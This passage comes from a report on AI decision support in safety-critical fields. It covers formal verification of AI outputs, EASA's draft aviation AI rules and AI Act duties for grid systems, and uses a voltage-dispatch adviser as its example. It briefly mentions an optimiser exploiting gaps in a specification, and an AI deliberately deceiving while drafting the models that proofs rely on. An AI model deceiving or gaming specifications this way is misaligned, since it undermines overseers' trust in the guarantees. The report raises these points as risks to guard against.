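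For physical systems this is a good answer, but the list can still have gaps. Tan's approved stress rule for the wing spar left out one end of the beam, and the hospital schedule's check left out the shared scope. A capable optimiser makes such gaps more dangerous. If a dispatch specification omits the limit on one line, and overloading that line saves money, the AI will tend to find a plan that overloads it, and the proof of that plan would still be correct.

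Ammann suggests using AI to search for such gaps by producing surprising plans that the specification would allow. An engineer who sees a plan that empties the tank will notice that the specification has no minimum level. This can reveal many omissions, but no search can show that none remain.

### Whether proofs can scale

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification. Ammann largely agrees, but points out that the gatekeeper verifies the model's output, such as a dispatch or a small controller, and not the model itself.

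Even so, people used to need years to write the proofs for a modest program. In early 2025, Ammann cited rapid progress as a reason for optimism, noting that the best success rate on a benchmark of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. The critic from the workshop called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a later, large demonstration for software, in which its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, the proofs total 180 million lines, an average of almost 1.5 million per library. No person could review that much, so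 the result relies on a program that checks every step. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes similar work by other companies, including a case in which an AI agent proved that a faster version of an arithmetic library was equivalent to the original.

The effort of writing proofs is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2024, at least for software. But compiled code is unusually easy to model, because the processor's manual defines what each instruction does. There is no such manual for a river, a patient or an ageing electrical transformer. These results are consistent with Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proving than with building models and collecting data.

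Ammann expects AI to help with modelling too, by drafting parts of a model and pointing out contradictions. But Ammann warns against fully automating this work, because mistakes or deliberate deception by the AI could then end up in the model that every guarantee depends on. Experts would still have to read and approve the models and specifications, and the 2026 thesis predicts that they will matter more as proofs become easier to produce.

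## European rules: what evidence an assessor must be shown

Two sets of European rules will largely decide what evidence the makers of AI decision support must produce. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has proposed rules for AI in aviation but not yet finalized them. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers some uses in power grids, hospitals and other places where a fault could hurt people, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

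### EASA's levels of AI

In a concept paper on machine learning, EASA classifies systems by how much they leave to people. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, assistance | Gathers or analyses information | Shows a pilot where the runway is |
| 1B, assistance | Helps a person choose an action | Recommends a diversion airport |
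| 2A, teaming | Acts under a person's direction | Flies a route change that the pilot has requested |
| 2B, teaming | Decides and acts while a person supervises | Shares the handling of an emergency with the pilot |
| 3, advanced automation | Decides and acts with little or no supervision | Makes a drone's avoidance turns |

The same network can be at different levels depending on its use. The ACAS Xu networks would be at Level 1B if they advised a remote pilot, and at a higher level if the drone carried out the turns itself. The concept paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, which include most decision support.

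### Learning assurance

Makers of conventional avionics software have to trace their code back to written requirements. This doesn't work for a trained network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. EASA's answer is learning assurance, which replaces that link with evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. For a runway detector, the steps would be roughly these:

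1. Developers write down what the detector must do and its operational design domain (the conditions in which it has to work).
2. They collect and label images, show that the images cover this domain, and set some aside for testing.
3. They document the network's design and the training procedure, then train it.
4. They measure the trained model's performance on the test images, and check that small changes to an image don't cause large changes in the output.
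5. They convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.
6. Someone independent of the training work confirms that the developers handled the data properly throughout.

The fifth step matters because rounding can invalidate a proof about the network on paper.

Learning assurance provides good traceability of how a model was developed. EASA also expects the system to record enough data in operation for investigators to explain its behaviour afterwards. A careful development process makes faults less likely but does not rule them out. Where the evidence leaves too much risk, the concept paper calls for mitigation, such as a monitor with a conventional backup. For a hard limit, this kind of runtime check is usually a stronger guarantee than learning assurance.

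### Where a proof counts and where testing is enough

Since the early 2010s, a supplement to aviation's main software standard has let developers use formal proofs in place of some tests of conventional code. For machine learning, EASA's concept paper lets developers use formal methods to show that a trained model is stable and robust, but they may offer test results instead. The amount of evidence required depends on the AI level and on how dangerous a failure would be.

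In practice, the choice between proof and simulation depends mostly on the inputs. A collision avoidance network has five, so its developers can state a property and prove it over a whole range of encounters. If they offered only simulations, an assessor would have good reason to ask why, since Bak and Tran found collisions that millions of simulated encounters had missed. Even with a proof, the assessor would also need a closed-loop argument.

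Most of the evidence for a camera-based runway detector has to come from testing, which can't show that catastrophic failures are as rare as they must be on an airliner. No current method can supply the missing evidence for the camera alone, so the designer has to give it a less critical role or pair it with an instrument that fails for different reasons.

### The aviation rules are still drafts

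The concept paper is guidance. EASA took its first step towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, and that the public had three months to comment.

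These specifications are generic. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to the regulations for each part of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). EASA's list of regulations to amend includes those on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology, so an applicant would still have to agree with EASA on whether a given property needs a proof or a test.

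A joint industry standard should make that easier. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, set up a committee on AI in 2019. Its main standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, will set out a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee met it. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists several companion documents due by June 2027. One is an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, so the first edition probably won't be enough for systems that learn by trial and error.

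### When the AI Act counts a system as high-risk

The AI Act's detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can become high-risk.

The first, under Article 6(1), is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product. Radiotherapy planning software will usually be high-risk because it is a medical device. Aircraft belong to a group of products to which the Act's duties do not apply directly. Instead, aviation rules have to take the Act's requirements into account. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery into the same group.

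The second way, under Article 6(2), is for the system's use to be listed in Annex III. One entry covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The July regulation defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Tools used solely for optimisation, efficiency or convenience don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

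The Commission's draft guidelines are narrower. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the government must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. So the same software could be high-risk at a national grid operator but unregulated at a small one.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on the draft. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns. It excludes systems that forecast demand, warn of outages or forecast imbalances between supply and demand, although the Commission acknowledges that a fault in an imbalance forecasting system could affect grid stability. It also excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for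 a human operator to check, which sounds very much like the high-risk example. A supplier would struggle to tell the two apart, so this part of the draft needs rewriting.

### What the Act requires

The table lists the main duties relevant to traceability, hard limits and checking, based on the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider is the company that supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

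| Articles | Duty | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider identifies risks, reduces them and judges whether the rest are acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| 11, 18 | The provider writes technical documentation and keeps it for ten years | How strong the evidence in it must be |
| 12, 19, 26 | The system logs events automatically, and provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | Which events to log |
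| 14, 26 | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and the deployer assigns competent staff | How often they must catch a wrong output |
| 15 | The system is appropriately accurate, and as resilient to errors and faults as possible | Which measure of accuracy, what level, and whether to test or prove it |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record items such as the input data that led to a match. No such list exists for power grids. Present methods can easily produce logs of this kind, so the Act could have asked for more.

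The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closest to a rule on hard limits. It requires the provider's instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how it was measured, and it lets the provider achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. But it doesn't distinguish a limit that must never be broken from an average error, and it doesn't mention formal verification, so a provider can comply by testing alone.

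Under Article 14, users must be able to guard against automation bias. Current methods can give an operator a stop button and a clear display, but they can't show that the operator will notice a bad recommendation. The physicists who missed wrong radiotherapy margins could also have intervened.

### The new dates and the missing standards

These duties were due to apply to grid systems on 2 August 2026. The July regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

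Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a supplier that sells one dispatch adviser in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is less clear when retraining a neural network on new data counts as a significant design change, which matters for a grid adviser because it would need retraining regularly.

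The delay was mainly due to late technical standards, which are meant to turn words such as "appropriate" into something a company can test. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover areas including logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. The standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one with official recognition can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. The Commission acknowledges that CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline.

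To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier round of comments goes well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says any comments from that round will then go into the next version. The first editions may therefore contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Estonian standards body EVS explains that it helps companies meet Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work. It does not specify how large a voltage violation is acceptable. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows that the standards for risk management, logging, transparency and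 human oversight are still in draft. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that a related international standard was closer to completion in June.

### A dispatch adviser that can break a limit

Suppose a company sells an adviser built on the neural network that Giraud and colleagues trained with a penalty to predict voltages on a 793-bus grid. A verifier has proved that the network's predicted voltages never fall outside the permitted band by more than 0.35 per unit. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05 per unit.

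The company first has to decide whether the adviser is high-risk. The draft guidelines suggest that it isn't if the company markets it as a way to cut generation costs, but an adviser that is promised to keep voltages within limits probably is. A system whose failure would endanger people also counts as high-risk, whatever its purpose. An independent power-flow check on every recommendation would help the company argue that the adviser isn't high-risk, because a fault in the adviser alone would then do no harm. The rules therefore sensibly encourage such a check. But the check is conventional software, so the AI Act wouldn't cover it either, and its quality would fall under grid regulation.

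If the adviser is high-risk, its technical documentation would have to describe the network, its training data and its tests. To avoid overstating the proof, the documentation should also state that the proof assumes every load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value and every line is in service, and that the ceiling applies to predicted voltages, which may differ from the real ones.

Article 9 would require the company to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company could not justify a possible voltage violation of 0.35 per unit without other safeguards, so it would have to rely on a runtime check and a fallback dispatch, which Article 15 allows, and show that both work in time.

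The instructions for use must then declare the adviser's accuracy. The company could state the ceiling of 0.35, the test result of 0.05 and the conditions for each. It might prefer to quote only how close the adviser comes to the lowest cost, because that sounds much better. An assessor should reject that, because the Act requires the "relevant" metrics. However, no finished standard yet defines which metrics are relevant for a power grid.

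The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, times and any changes that users make. The adviser should also log the versions of the network and the grid model, the result of the runtime check, and whether the fallback took over. At one recommendation every five minutes, six months of loads and predicted voltages would take only about a gigabyte. The company has no good reason to delete this data after six months, since investigations of large blackouts can take longer.

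Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a checklist for the testing, which covers whether the provider has documented error rates and limits and tested the system in difficult or imperfect conditions. For the adviser, those conditions would include a failed meter, a line out of service and loads outside the proven range. The checklist takes yes-or-no answers, so a company could tick every box and still have an unsafe adviser. If the company wants evidence that human oversight works, the operator's staff would also have to use the adviser in trials that include some deliberately bad recommendations.

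The company itself would check all this. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. For a grid adviser, Article 43 lets the company compare its own documentation and quality management with the Act and then sign a declaration that the system complies. A national authority can demand the documents later and order changes. If the adviser causes a serious and irreversible disruption of the grid, the company must report it within two days. Before any such demand or disruption, the customer is likely to be the only outsider who examines the proof. A grid operator should therefore ask for the network and the verified property, and run a second verifier on them.

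Providers in other fields face more scrutiny. EASA assesses aircraft systems itself or through the authorities it works with, and an outside body usually assesses radiotherapy software. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow recognised standards, and the July regulation keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI.

### Too much or too little?

Companies have complained mainly about the burden. In the July regulation, the EU acknowledges that delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. Besides setting new dates, the regulation gives smaller companies a simpler documentation form and lets the Commission remove duties that duplicate those in product law. Companies are right to complain about the timing, since they can't easily prove that a system's accuracy is "appropriate" before anyone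 has said how to measure it. It is harder to argue that the duties themselves are excessive for a dispatch adviser, because a careful supplier would keep these logs and run these tests anyway.

Researchers have mostly argued that the duties are vague or incomplete. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine-learning research to identify difficulties in putting Article 15 into practice, and expresses the hope that the standards will resolve them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible, or from oversight that exists only on paper, and such logs don't show either.

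The pilots who diverted to Hanover illustrate the second problem. A log would contain the same airport data, recommendation and acceptance whether or not the pilot had thought about the other traffic. For a grid adviser, the log could at least record whether the operator opened the power-flow results before accepting a dispatch, and how long the results stayed on screen.
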